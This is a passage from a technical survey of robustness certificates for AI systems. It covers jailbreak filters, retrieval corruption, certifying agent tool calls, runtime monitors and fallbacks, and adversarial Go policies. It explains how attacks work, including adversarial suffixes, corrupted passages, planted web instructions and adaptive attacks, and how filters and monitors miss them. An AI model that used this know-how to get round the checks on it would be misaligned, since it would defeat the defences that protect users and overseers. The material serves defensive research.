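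A filter that flagged everything would have a certified rate of 100%, so the designer also needs to measure how many harmless requests get through. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, independently each time, it would refuse 2% of harmless requests with 21 checks per request and 89% with 2,211. Real errors are far from independent, because the checked texts share most of their words. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless requests and the DistilBERT version passed 98%.

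The DistilBERT filter had also been trained on harmless requests with tokens deleted. When it allowed for blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in a request, it still passed 98.3% of harmless requests and took 0.3 seconds for each request. Checking for scattered tokens was much slower, taking 4.6 seconds for four tokens and 28 seconds for six, although the filter still passed 99.2% of harmless requests.

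For suffix attacks, checking a random 30% of the prompts left after deletion caught more than 90% of the attacked requests in under 0.03 seconds, but this shortcut has no certificate. The deletions are essential. When the same filter checked only the full prompt, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, applies randomised smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on them, and follows the majority result. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack then succeeds with probability at most ε.

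Suppose the random changes alter at least k characters of the attack 90% of the time, and ε is 0.1. The attack then fails on each copy with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it fails on a majority of 11 copies about 99% of the time. This takes 11 calls to the model instead of one. The perturbation set contains only attacks that break this easily, so it may leave out a persuasive request in plain English, which could still work with many typos.

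In *CluCERT*, which covers synonym substitutions, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) say the main weaknesses of earlier text certificates are loose bounds and the computation needed for repeated sampling. Their method groups altered versions of a prompt by meaning and discards the noisy ones. They report better bounds with less computation than existing certified methods. Like erase-and-check, both of these methods certify a single response.

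### Corrupted documents

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a language model passages from a search to help it answer a question. The usual perturbation set lets an attacker corrupt a limited number of these passages and write anything in them. The radius is therefore the maximum number of corrupted passages, and the designer doesn't have to measure the distance between texts.

Without a defence, a model can be fooled often even when the radius, here the number of corrupted passages, is small. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fact-checking and found that it was fooled 0.4% of the time with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. In an earlier version of the study, a programming error left one corrupted passage in the supposedly clean baseline, so the radius was wrong by one.

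*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which limits each passage's influence by splitting the passages into groups, getting a separate answer from each group, and combining the answers. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword, then gives the model the most frequent keywords, but not the passages, to write the final answer.

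For example, suppose a search returns ten passages, each forms its own group, and a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be listed. The attacker controls one passage. A keyword that appears in three or more of the nine honest answers is always on the list. A keyword that appears in exactly two is listed only if the attacker adds it, and a keyword that appears in fewer than two is never listed. If four keywords appear in exactly two honest answers, there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible lists, whatever the attacker's passage contains. If the model's output is deterministic, a program can generate all 16 final answers and check that each is correct.

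The system in this example calls the model 11 times per question, ten for the passages and one for the final answer. The main tests mostly assume one corrupted passage out of ten. In these tests, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions in the RealtimeQA dataset correctly when nothing was corrupted, and its certified accuracy was 38%. An ordinary RAG system answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy. No method can do well when malicious passages outnumber the useful honest ones, unless it has another source of information.

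Computing this certificate requires the correct answer and the honest passages, which are known in a test but not in a live system. The 38% is therefore a rate for questions like those in the test, and a user can't tell whether a particular answer is certified. *RAGSentinel* (2026) and *PRA-RAG* (2026) propose other methods with provable guarantees for combining evidence from several passages.

Attackers may also corrupt some of the model's training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers certificates for generated text and agents' tool calls under this kind of attack.

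### Certifying one tool call

An agent usually chooses which tool to call by reading short descriptions. These descriptions have "no natural perturbation radius", according to *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025). Its method, LLMCert-T, samples from a distribution of realistic tools an attacker might add to the agent's list and derives statistical bounds on how often the agent still chooses a suitable tool. When the added tools had superficial signs of credibility, the upper bound was 0.20. Even when the list always included a suitable tool, the upper bound stayed below 0.50. These upper bounds certify a weakness rather than a minimum level of performance, and they depend on the chosen distribution.

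A tool can also return a misleading record without any attack, such as one with the wrong source label or a slightly outdated number. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies the decision to act on such a record. Its perturbation set allows one labelling fault together with a limited numerical error, and the system approves an action only if it would be permitted for every record in the set.

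In one example, an agent tries to approve a transaction because a credit check returned a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 for a credit check, but 0.52 if the score really came from a sanctions screen. The score may also be off by 0.10. Either fault alone leaves the score under the limit, since 0.46 is below 0.52 and 0.56 is below 0.60. With both faults, 0.56 exceeds 0.52, so CAGE refuses the approval and sends the case to a person. Checking the faults separately would have missed this, just as separate guarantees for wind and bad readings didn't protect the drone.

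The check takes fairly little computation because a record has few plausible labels. In the tests, one fault led to between 8 and 18 possibilities, and CAGE checks them all. The certificate applies to the approval rules themselves if they exist as a program, but if a neural network has learned them from examples, it covers only the network, which may have learned them wrongly. Delattre and colleagues report that CAGE removed the wrong approvals that arose within the set while leaving a useful share of decisions to the agent. The set does not include fabricated records or compromised tools.

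CAGE's decision rule also ignores free text. Instructions planted in a web page can change which action the agent proposes, but not whether the rule permits that action.

### Certifying a sequence of actions

A certificate for one step gives only a weak guarantee for a long task. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) covers conversations in which the attacker can adapt at every turn. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, given that the conversation has been safe so far, then all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 82% over 20 turns and 37% over 100.

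The true risk may be lower than the sum of the steps' risks if failures tend to occur together. Three steps that each fail 5% of the time have a combined risk of up to 15%, but only 5% if they always fail on the same cases. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studies how much of this reduction a finite audit can prove. With three or more steps, knowing how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine the total risk.

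*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) certifies whole sequences of tool calls with a robust MDP. The designer describes the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it can write files and whether it is inside a protected directory. Logs of past tool calls provide estimated probabilities for what each type of call does in each situation, and an L1 ball around each estimate allows for error. Robust value iteration bounds the probability that the agent does something irreversible and harmful before the task ends. A filter blocks calls until that bound meets the designer's limit, and the agent can always stop and hand over to a person.

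The calculation assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous call the filter permits, so the bound holds for any language model behind the filter, including one following an attacker's instructions. The designer therefore needs a perturbation set only for how the software responds to calls, not for text, and the software's responses are easier to observe.

Rare harms still require a great deal of data. The radius of each ball is

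β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) R / δ ) )

where n is the number of logged calls of that type in that situation, k the number of possible outcomes, R the number of situation–action pairs and δ the accepted chance that some ball misses the truth. Take k = 3, R = 100, δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000. Then β is 0.097, and even if none of the 2,000 calls caused harm, the adversary can move half of β, or 4.8%, onto the harmful outcome. Over ten such calls, the bound on the risk is 39%. Bringing it down to 1% would take about 4.7 million logged calls of each type. In practice, a filter would block most calls that can lead directly to harm, and the bound matters for those that remain.

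Baheri and Wei tested one filter with seven agents, six of them built on language models, in a simulated file system and saw no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. If these episodes are representative, the true rate of unsafe outcomes is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The filter also protected against a hazard that never appeared in the logs, whereas a version that used the observed frequencies without adjustment certified the system as safe and then failed. The method needs no training, and a short sorting procedure finds each worst-case distribution.

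The guarantee holds only if the designer has listed every possible outcome of each call. The chosen facts must also contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. If they leave out a little of this information, a designer who can bound its effect can give a guarantee with a higher bound on the risk. An agent could still cause harm that none of the facts record, such as leaking a file through an email that the filter permits.

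Other systems certify sequences with rules instead of probabilities. *ToolGate* (2026) and *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) attach to each tool conditions that must hold before and after a call. If the conditions are correct and every step satisfies them, the whole sequence is safe by induction. In the second system, a small program checks the proofs and blocks the agent at the first step that fails. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly recommends designing agents so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action. This limits which tasks the agents can do.

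### Reliability without a formal set

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attempt to make a language model highly reliable without defining a perturbation set. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. People then wrote examples that fooled the classifier, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested changes, and the team added these to the training data.

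The training doubled the average time attackers needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. In a separate test of about 100,000 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, so the test couldn't show the improvement that the attackers had noticed. All the classifiers used very strict thresholds and rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked the accepted ones about as much as unfiltered text.

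People could write anything, so there was no defined set to search or certify. The time needed to find a failure measures how hard it was for those people to fool the classifier, and others may do better. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that measuring very low failure rates requires better methods than random sampling.

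More recent tests of uncertified defences have had similar results. In adaptive testing, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

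## Measuring and reducing conservatism

A strong guarantee can require giving up too much performance, as with the text filter that flags every request, so a designer needs to measure both the guarantee and the performance lost. For an agent, this loss is called the price of robustness, which is the nominal return of the best nominal policy minus that of the robust policy.

For the two bridges at a radius of 0.2, the routes compare as follows:

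| Route | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 |

The robust policy takes the detour, which gives up 2.1 of nominal return and raises the guarantee by 1.1. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely the worst case is. If only the nominal model and the worst case were possible, crossing would have the higher expected return unless the worst case had a probability above 2.1/3.2, or about 66%. A courier who needs a return of at least 6 might still prefer the detour.

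### Three sources of excess caution

A policy can be too cautious because the perturbation set contains environments that can't occur, because a relaxation gives a bound far below the true worst case, or because the objective gives all the weight to an environment that can occur but almost never does. These problems have different remedies, and the same number can result from any of them. Suppose a solver reports that crossing the bridges guarantees only 4.9. The designer can trace the cause as follows:

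1. Find the environment behind the number, and check that it belongs to the stated set and that the policy really does this badly there. If the set contains no such environment, the relaxation is too loose.
2. If it does contain one, check the hazard list and the data to see whether that environment could occur. If it couldn't, the set is too large.
3. If it could, the remaining caution comes from the objective.

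The robot's worst-case return of 4.9 assumes that the success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on both bridges. Suppose instead that the bridges cross two channels of the same river, on either side of an island, and a fixed amount of floodwater divides between them. The designer might then let the two probabilities fall by 0.2 in total, which rules out 0.7 on both. The worst case for crossing is now a fall of 0.2 on one bridge, which gives 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 6.3, slightly less than the 6.4 from an equal split. The detour returns 6, so the robot should cross. But robust value iteration ignores the shared limit, as it did with the ferry and the ford, so it still calculates 4.9 for crossing and chooses the detour. Rectangularity causes this mistake, which lowers the nominal return from 8.1 to 6 and the guaranteed return from 6.3 to 6.

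Now suppose the designer lets each probability fall by 0.2, but the bridges cross different rivers and no known hazard affects both. The figure of 4.9 is correct for the stated set, but the set is too large, and the remedy is a smaller one, such as a budgeted set. If a regional flood could weaken both bridges once in fifty years, the set and the bound are both right, and the robot would cross only under a different objective.

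The first check is harder for a neural network, because a verifier that returns a bound may not identify an environment that attains it. The designer can run an attack, but a gap between the attack and the certificate may only mean that the attack is weak. The designer can also keep the set fixed and tighten the bound, for example by allowing more splits in branch and bound. If the certificate rises, the relaxation caused at least part of the gap.

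### Factor sets and state-rectangular sets in practice

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, compared perturbation sets built from shared factors with state-rectangular sets on two small problems. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine that passes through eight stages of wear. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient with five possible states of health, and lower doses give a higher reward while the patient is alive. Both kinds of set limited the change in any single probability to τ, with τ at 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09.

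The table gives the results for τ = 0.09, scaled so that the best nominal policy earns 100 in the nominal model. The last column is an average over 10,000 random environments in which each transition probability is within 0.09 of its nominal value.

| Problem and set | Worst case, nominal policy | Worst case, robust policy | Nominal return, robust policy | Random errors, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
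| Machine, factor | 90.04 | 90.04 | 100.00 | 97.55 |
| Machine, state-rectangular | 85.46 | 86.62 | 97.81 | 95.79 |
| Patient, factor | 35.63 | 36.56 | 92.92 | 73.77 |
| Patient, state-rectangular | 31.51 | 38.69 | 89.56 | 64.94 |

For the machine, the robust policy for the factor set was identical to the nominal policy at all three values of τ, because the nominal policy already had the best worst-case return. The state-rectangular policy lost 2.19 of nominal return and gained 1.16 in the worst case, a ratio close to the robot's. It also chose some actions at random, which Goyal and Grand-Clement note can be hard to interpret and to put into practice.

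The patient results are less clear. The factor policy gave up 7.08 to gain 0.93, while the state-rectangular policy gave up 10.44 to gain 7.18. The state-rectangular policy therefore gained more protection for each unit it gave up, although it did worse under random errors. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor set is the less conservative model. But the worst-case figures of 36.56 and 38.69 refer to different sets, neither of which contains the other, so they don't show which policy is more robust. Evaluating both policies on both sets would allow that comparison.

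The links between states also seem unlikely to explain the difference, because Grand-Clément and colleagues later found that a policy's worst case over a factor set is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The size of the sets is a more plausible explanation. For the machine, the factor set limits the total change in any one transition distribution to √10 × τ, or about 3.2τ. The state-rectangular set allows √20 × τ, or about 4.5τ, for the two actions in a state together, and the adversary can apply most or all of this to the action the policy takes.

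### Learning which environment it is

A policy without memory stays equally cautious however much evidence it sees. The machine with two levers and two possible wirings shows how much this can cost. If the wiring stays fixed, Grand-Clément's formulas give these guarantees:

- best stationary policy: ½ × γ/(1 − γ²)
- policy that learns from the first transition: γ/(1 − γ²) − γ/2

With a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantees are 2.37 for the agent without memory and 4.29 for the agent that learns, as given earlier. The first agent loses half of every reward, while the second loses half of only the first reward, so the gap widens when later rewards count for more. At a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantees are 24.9 and 49.3, out of a possible 49.7. Both agents face the same perturbation set, so the improvement doesn't come from ruling out perturbations in advance.

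The gain disappears if the adversary can choose the wiring again at each visit. Similarly, if a designer allows a parcel's weight to change every second, just to be safe, the robot can't use anything it learns about the weight by lifting the parcel.

Some parameters are much easier to learn than others. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot arm that must put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, while the farther one accepts all sizes. After a few movements, the arm can estimate how strongly it responds to commands, but it can't learn the peg's size without trying a box. It should therefore adapt to how strongly it responds but remain cautious about the peg's size.

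Their method, SIRSA, does this in three steps:

1. The agent starts with a set of possible parameter values, described by a centre and a width.
2. Several networks predict the true parameters from the agent's recent history. The average of their predictions becomes the new centre, and their spread becomes the new width.
3. The policy takes the current set as an input and acts cautiously with respect to whatever is still uncertain.

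Because training covers many different sets, the designer doesn't need to train a new policy for each one. Xie and colleagues tested each method on 20 new sets, sampling 50 environments from each. The table shows the lowest return in the sample before the slash and the average after it.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| One robust policy for the full range of parameters | 2,272 / 2,717 | 43.2 / 75.1 |
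| Robust policy that takes the set as an input | 3,806 / 4,477 | 70.6 / 96.9 |
| Identification, then maximising the average | 3,774 / 4,393 | 73.7 / 101.3 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 / 4,872 | 83.4 / 109.5 |

The policy trained for the full range did worst on both measures, which fits the idea that an unnecessarily large set makes an agent too cautious. But part of the gap probably reflects how well each method trained. When Xie and colleagues tested HalfCheetah on the full range, that policy earned only 1,516, compared with 3,360 for the robust policy that takes the set as an input and 4,281 for SIRSA. An oversized set can't explain this result, because the policy was tested on the same set it was trained for. On a third robot, all the methods did about equally well.

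SIRSA also did best when HalfCheetah's parameters changed every 50 steps. Learning still helped here because the changes were random and slow enough for the agent to adapt. These results don't guarantee worst-case performance, however, because the lowest of 50 samples may be well above the true minimum. The networks can also all be wrong in the same way, in which case the narrowed set may leave out the real environment.

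*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent adapt only by choosing from a short list of policies computed in advance. In the paper's example, a motor has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses a calibration c from the multiples of 1/8. It succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². With the single calibration ½, the success probability is up to 1/4 lower than with the best calibration for the true slip. If the agent can choose from 0, ½ and 1, this shortfall is at most 1/16, and with five evenly spaced calibrations it is at most 1/64.

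For larger problems, the method builds the list by dividing the perturbation set into cells and finding a policy for each. It evaluates every policy in every cell, then groups policies with similar shortfalls to reduce the list to the desired length. During the task, the agent uses a standard trial-and-error rule to choose among the remaining policies. The figures for the motor assume that the agent uses the best calibration from the start, so they exclude any failures that occur while it searches for that calibration.

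### Judging a policy by its regret

The shortfall in the motor example is the policy's regret, as in Savage's criterion. A policy's largest regret over a set U is

max over P in U of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ]

and minimax regret chooses the policy for which this is smallest. At a radius of 0.2, crossing the bridges has a largest regret of 1.1, when both success probabilities are 0.7 and the detour would have earned 6 instead of 4.9. The detour has a largest regret of 4, when both crossings are certain to succeed and would have earned 10. Between these two choices, minimax regret therefore favours crossing. If the robot may randomise, it can do slightly better by crossing 78% of the time, which reduces the largest regret to 0.86.

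Minimax regret gives up the highest possible worst-case return. A robot that always crosses may still earn as little as 4.9, and its only guarantee is that no other policy would have earned over 1.1 more in the same environment. In an environment that is bad for every policy, a policy can have low regret and still earn very little. This may be acceptable for a courier who competes with others on the same roads, but not for a drone that needs enough battery to land.

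Regret also depends on the favourable end of the set, which max-min ignores here. If the designer caps the success probabilities at 0.9, the detour's largest regret drops from 4 to 2.1. The upper limits therefore need as much evidence as the lower ones. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* notes that max-min tends to produce conservative policies and applies the regret criterion to uncertain rewards.

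The calculation for the robot is easy because the two routes share no uncertain move, so we can find the worst return of one and the best return of the other separately. In general, the two policies may cross the same bridge, and an adversary that makes it less reliable lowers the return of both. Engelen and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the lowest regret is NP-hard even for state-action-rectangular sets, for which the max-min problem is comparatively easy.

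One of their examples shows what goes wrong. Two policies depend on the same uncertain move, which has a bad outcome with probability x. After a bad outcome, one policy returns to the start and tries again, while the other gets nothing more. With a discount factor of ½, the first policy's advantage is

x(1 − x)/(4 − x)

This difference is zero at x = 0, where a second attempt is never needed, and at x = 1, where every attempt fails. It is largest at about x = 0.54. Checking only the two extremes is enough to find a policy's worst return here, but it would make the policies wrongly appear equally good.

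*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a dynamic-programming method that minimises regret exactly when the uncertainties are independent. When they are linked, a variant lets the designer trade accuracy for less computation. An exact method can still be slow, and the hardness result means almost certainly no method is fast on every problem of this kind.

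### Averages and conditional value at risk

A soft-robust objective replaces the worst return with an average over the set, using weights that the designer chooses. Domain randomisation does this by sampling. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. In the form that Xie and colleagues use, it is the average return over the worst fraction α of the environments in the set. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it becomes the worst-case return.

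Suppose that each bridge's success probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.7 to 1, independently of the other's. Crossing then has the following values, compared with 6 for the detour:

| Fraction α | Near 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of crossing | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The robot crosses if α is above about 0.29. By choosing α, the designer decides how much of the bad end of the set should count.

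Neither objective protects the agent in every environment. A policy with a high average return can still drop a parcel in some environments. With CVaR at α = 0.25, the worst quarter of environments average 5.9, but the return in one of them can still be 4.9. Both objectives also need a probability distribution over the set, which max-min doesn't. If floods make low success probabilities more common than they are under the uniform distribution, every value in the table except the first is too high.

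A designer who can't justify such a distribution can instead maximise a weighted sum of the nominal and worst-case returns. With weight w on the nominal return, crossing has the same value as under a reward-preserving attack with α = w, and the robot crosses if w is above 0.34. Schott and colleagues derive a more general rule for such attacks, which is roughly that the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the nominal loss.

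A fixed policy's average return is easy to estimate. The designer samples environments, finds the policy's return in each and averages the results. This works whether or not the set is rectangular. If returns lie between 0 and 10, 1,000 samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.43 with 95% confidence. Estimating CVaR takes more samples when α is small, because only the worst fraction α of them counts.

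Finding the policy with the best average is much harder, as another encoding of 3-SAT shows. Each variable is a state in which the agent chooses "true" or "false", and each clause is an environment that leads the agent through that clause's variables one by one. The agent earns 1 as soon as one of its choices makes the clause true, and 0 if none does. A policy without memory must treat each variable the same way in every environment, so it can reach an average of 1 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Finding the best such policy is therefore NP-hard. CVaR includes the average as a special case, so optimizing it is no easier in general.

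Training methods find approximate solutions. SIRSA samples environments from the current set, sorts them by estimated return and adjusts the policy to do better in the worst fraction α. In the peg task, α = 0.5 gave the best results. Xie and colleagues found that setting α too low can make the agent overly conservative and harm its performance.

### What trained agents give up

No policy can beat the best nominal policy in the nominal model, so the true price of robustness is never negative. Measured prices are sometimes negative because ordinary training did not find the best nominal policy, as when Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the undisturbed reward on Hopper. The penalty made the agent more robust and better at its ordinary task, but a better nominal training method might outperform it on that task.

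*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* reports how the training radius affects the trade-off between nominal return and robustness. The average return in the nominal environment was 0.366 without robust training and fell to between about 0.33 and 0.35 at every positive radius tested, a loss of roughly 4% to 10%. Robust training consistently improved the return under a large change in the transitions, but the benefit levelled off beyond a training radius of 0.2. From there on, the returns stayed between 0.254 and 0.262, too close to rank the radii. A designer can run a similar sweep and choose the smallest radius at which performance stops improving, as long as the changes used in the test resemble those the agent will meet.

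Training for the worst case can also sacrifice little expected performance when the rewards are uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trained policies against the worst reward function consistent with an imperfect measure of what the designer wants. These policies had better worst-case returns than the alternatives and remained competitive on the expected true reward. A variant restricted the set to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which made it less cautious. It did best against the worst rewards of that form, but its performance declined when the test used features it hadn't seen in training, because the restricted set didn't protect against rewards outside it.

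*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, with 17 robust learning algorithms in one software library tested under 273 combinations of disturbances. The robust algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. The gains varied between tasks and were larger for agents that kept interacting with the environment during training than for agents that learned from a fixed log. The kind of disturbance an algorithm was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do well. A designer worried about wind therefore can't assume that a method built for changed dynamics is the best choice, and has to measure its return with and without wind on the actual task.

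## Checking that the real environment stays inside the set

Every guarantee so far depends on the real environment belonging to the perturbation set. No proof about the policy can establish this, so the designer needs evidence about the environment.

### Testing the premise before deployment

Some sets are much easier to check than others. If a certificate covers winds that push the delivery drone by up to 1 metre a second, a single push of 1.1 metres a second proves that the set is too small. The set for the two bridges limits probabilities instead. No single crossing can show that it is wrong, because even a bridge with a success probability of 0.7 fails 30% of the time. If flood damage has lowered a bridge's success probability to 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 150 crossings are enough to distinguish it from a bridge at 0.7, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. By then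 the robot will have failed about 75 times. It therefore helps to state a set in quantities that a sensor can measure directly.

The designer can also collect data in conditions that weren't used to build the set. If 300 test flights all stay inside it, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of flights in the same conditions would leave it. But the test conditions have to differ from the original ones in the way that deployment will. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites a 2018 study of neural networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays. Networks trained on images from one hospital did worse at other hospitals than on unseen images from the same hospital. Testing on a random sample of the first hospital's images would not have revealed this problem, so the designer needs to hold out whole hospitals, or whole streets and seasons in the drone's case. Even this can't cover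 conditions that don't exist yet, and Plaut points out that the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet a situation that wasn't possible during its training.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past data to set a limit with a known error rate, without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The designer gives each past flight a score, such as the strongest push during the flight. With 99 past flights, the 95th lowest score becomes the limit. If the next flight happens under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the limit with probability at most 5%. For n past flights and an error rate of α, the limit is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

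A certificate for pushes up to this limit then covers the next flight with probability at least 95%. That probability is an average over all flights, so the limit could fail on most stormy days if storms are rare. The guarantee also depends on the flights being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the limit may fail after a change of season. Finally, the score mustn't depend on the policy. For example, a limit on how far the drone strays from its line would stop being valid as soon as the designer retrained the drone.

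The same ranking can raise an alarm during operation. Let p be the share of flights, including the latest, whose scores are at least as high as the latest one. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 goes off on at most 1% of flights if conditions haven't changed. To detect a smaller but lasting change, the designer can start a running total at 1 and multiply it after each flight by

1 / (2√p)

If conditions stay the same, the chance that this total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the drone flies. The designer has to compare each flight with all the earlier ones and break ties at random. Six flights in a row with p = 0.05 would raise the total from 1 to 125. An alarm is evidence that conditions have changed, but it doesn't show that they have left the set. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence about whether conditions are still inside the set, because a first violent gust can do its damage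 before the total has grown.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor is a program that checks for signs that the environment is leaving the set, and hands control to a simpler fallback policy if it finds any. The fallback has to start early enough to work. Suppose a drone crossing a pond has a certificate for winds of up to 10 metres per second, and needs at most two minutes to fly back to land. If the monitor turns it back at 8 metres per second, the drone is safe as long as the wind never rises by more than 2 metres per second within two minutes. The designer no longer has to assume that the wind stays below 10 metres per second all day, but still has to assume that it rises no faster than this and that the wind sensor works.

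A monitor can miss a real departure from the set or raise a false alarm, and both mistakes can cause harm. Suppose the environment leaves the set on 100 of 100,000 flights. A monitor that detects 95% of these departures misses 5. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other flights, it triggers the fallback 1,094 times, and fewer than one alarm in ten is real. If the fallback fails 1% of the time, it fails on about 11 flights, more than the 5 the monitor missed.

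Making the monitor more sensitive can then cause more failures than it prevents. If it catches 99% of the dangerous flights but raises false alarms on 10% of the others, it misses only 1 dangerous flight, but the fallback runs 10,089 times and fails about 101 times. That is worse than having no monitor, even if every flight outside the set would have crashed. A sensitive monitor makes sense only with a fallback that is very safe in ordinary conditions.

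Detecting an unfamiliar situation can also be difficult. Plaut describes tests he and colleagues ran on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right wall, still skilfully avoiding enemies and gaps. They then let the agent call for a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level, and compared several rules for when to call.

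Two established detection methods, one based on disagreement among several networks and the other on a learned boundary around familiar data, did no better than calling for help at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that a small yellow coin in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. Two simple rules did better: calling for help when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and calling with a fixed probability at every time step. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so has more chances to call. The rule would be little help if running to the wall did serious damage. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

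These results come from one game, but they suggest that designers should test a monitor on the kind of change they fear rather than rely on its record with ordinary images. Plaut also recommends that the agent act cautiously while it waits for a person, since people may respond too slowly. The agent could do nothing, for example, but that isn't safe for the drone over the pond.

### Go programs and unfamiliar opponents

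In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, which prepares it for opponents that play roughly as it does. It has no certificate covering all legal play, so anyone who relied on its strength assumed its opponents would resemble those it had trained against.

In 2022 researchers trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the attacker won 97% of its games against a superhuman version, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by exploiting one mistake: KataGo misjudges the safety of a group of stones that forms a ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attacker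 still won games when KataGo made up to 10 million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned to play the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already implemented the first by adding hand-written ring positions to its training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives their results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same experiments.

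| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 network) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The May 2024 network isn't necessarily weaker than the December 2023 one, because it faced an attacker from a later round of training.

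The December 2023 network did withstand the original attacker, and the program from the nine rounds beat every earlier attacker it had met. One new attacker beat that program 81% of the time when the program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. In the nine rounds, learning to resist attacks also took only an eighteenth as much computation as finding them. But each new attacker needed only a fraction of the defender's training computation, and most of them found another version of the ring. People see little difference between these versions, but the defended networks had apparently learned each one separately. Another attack, which didn't use rings, induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 steps.

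The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the figures don't show how a current version of KataGo would do. Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents as one remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of that idea in a two-player fighting game. Most agents trained with two-player methods, including population-based ones, were harder to exploit than an agent trained for single-player play. But a newly trained opponent eventually beat all of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently with a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks.

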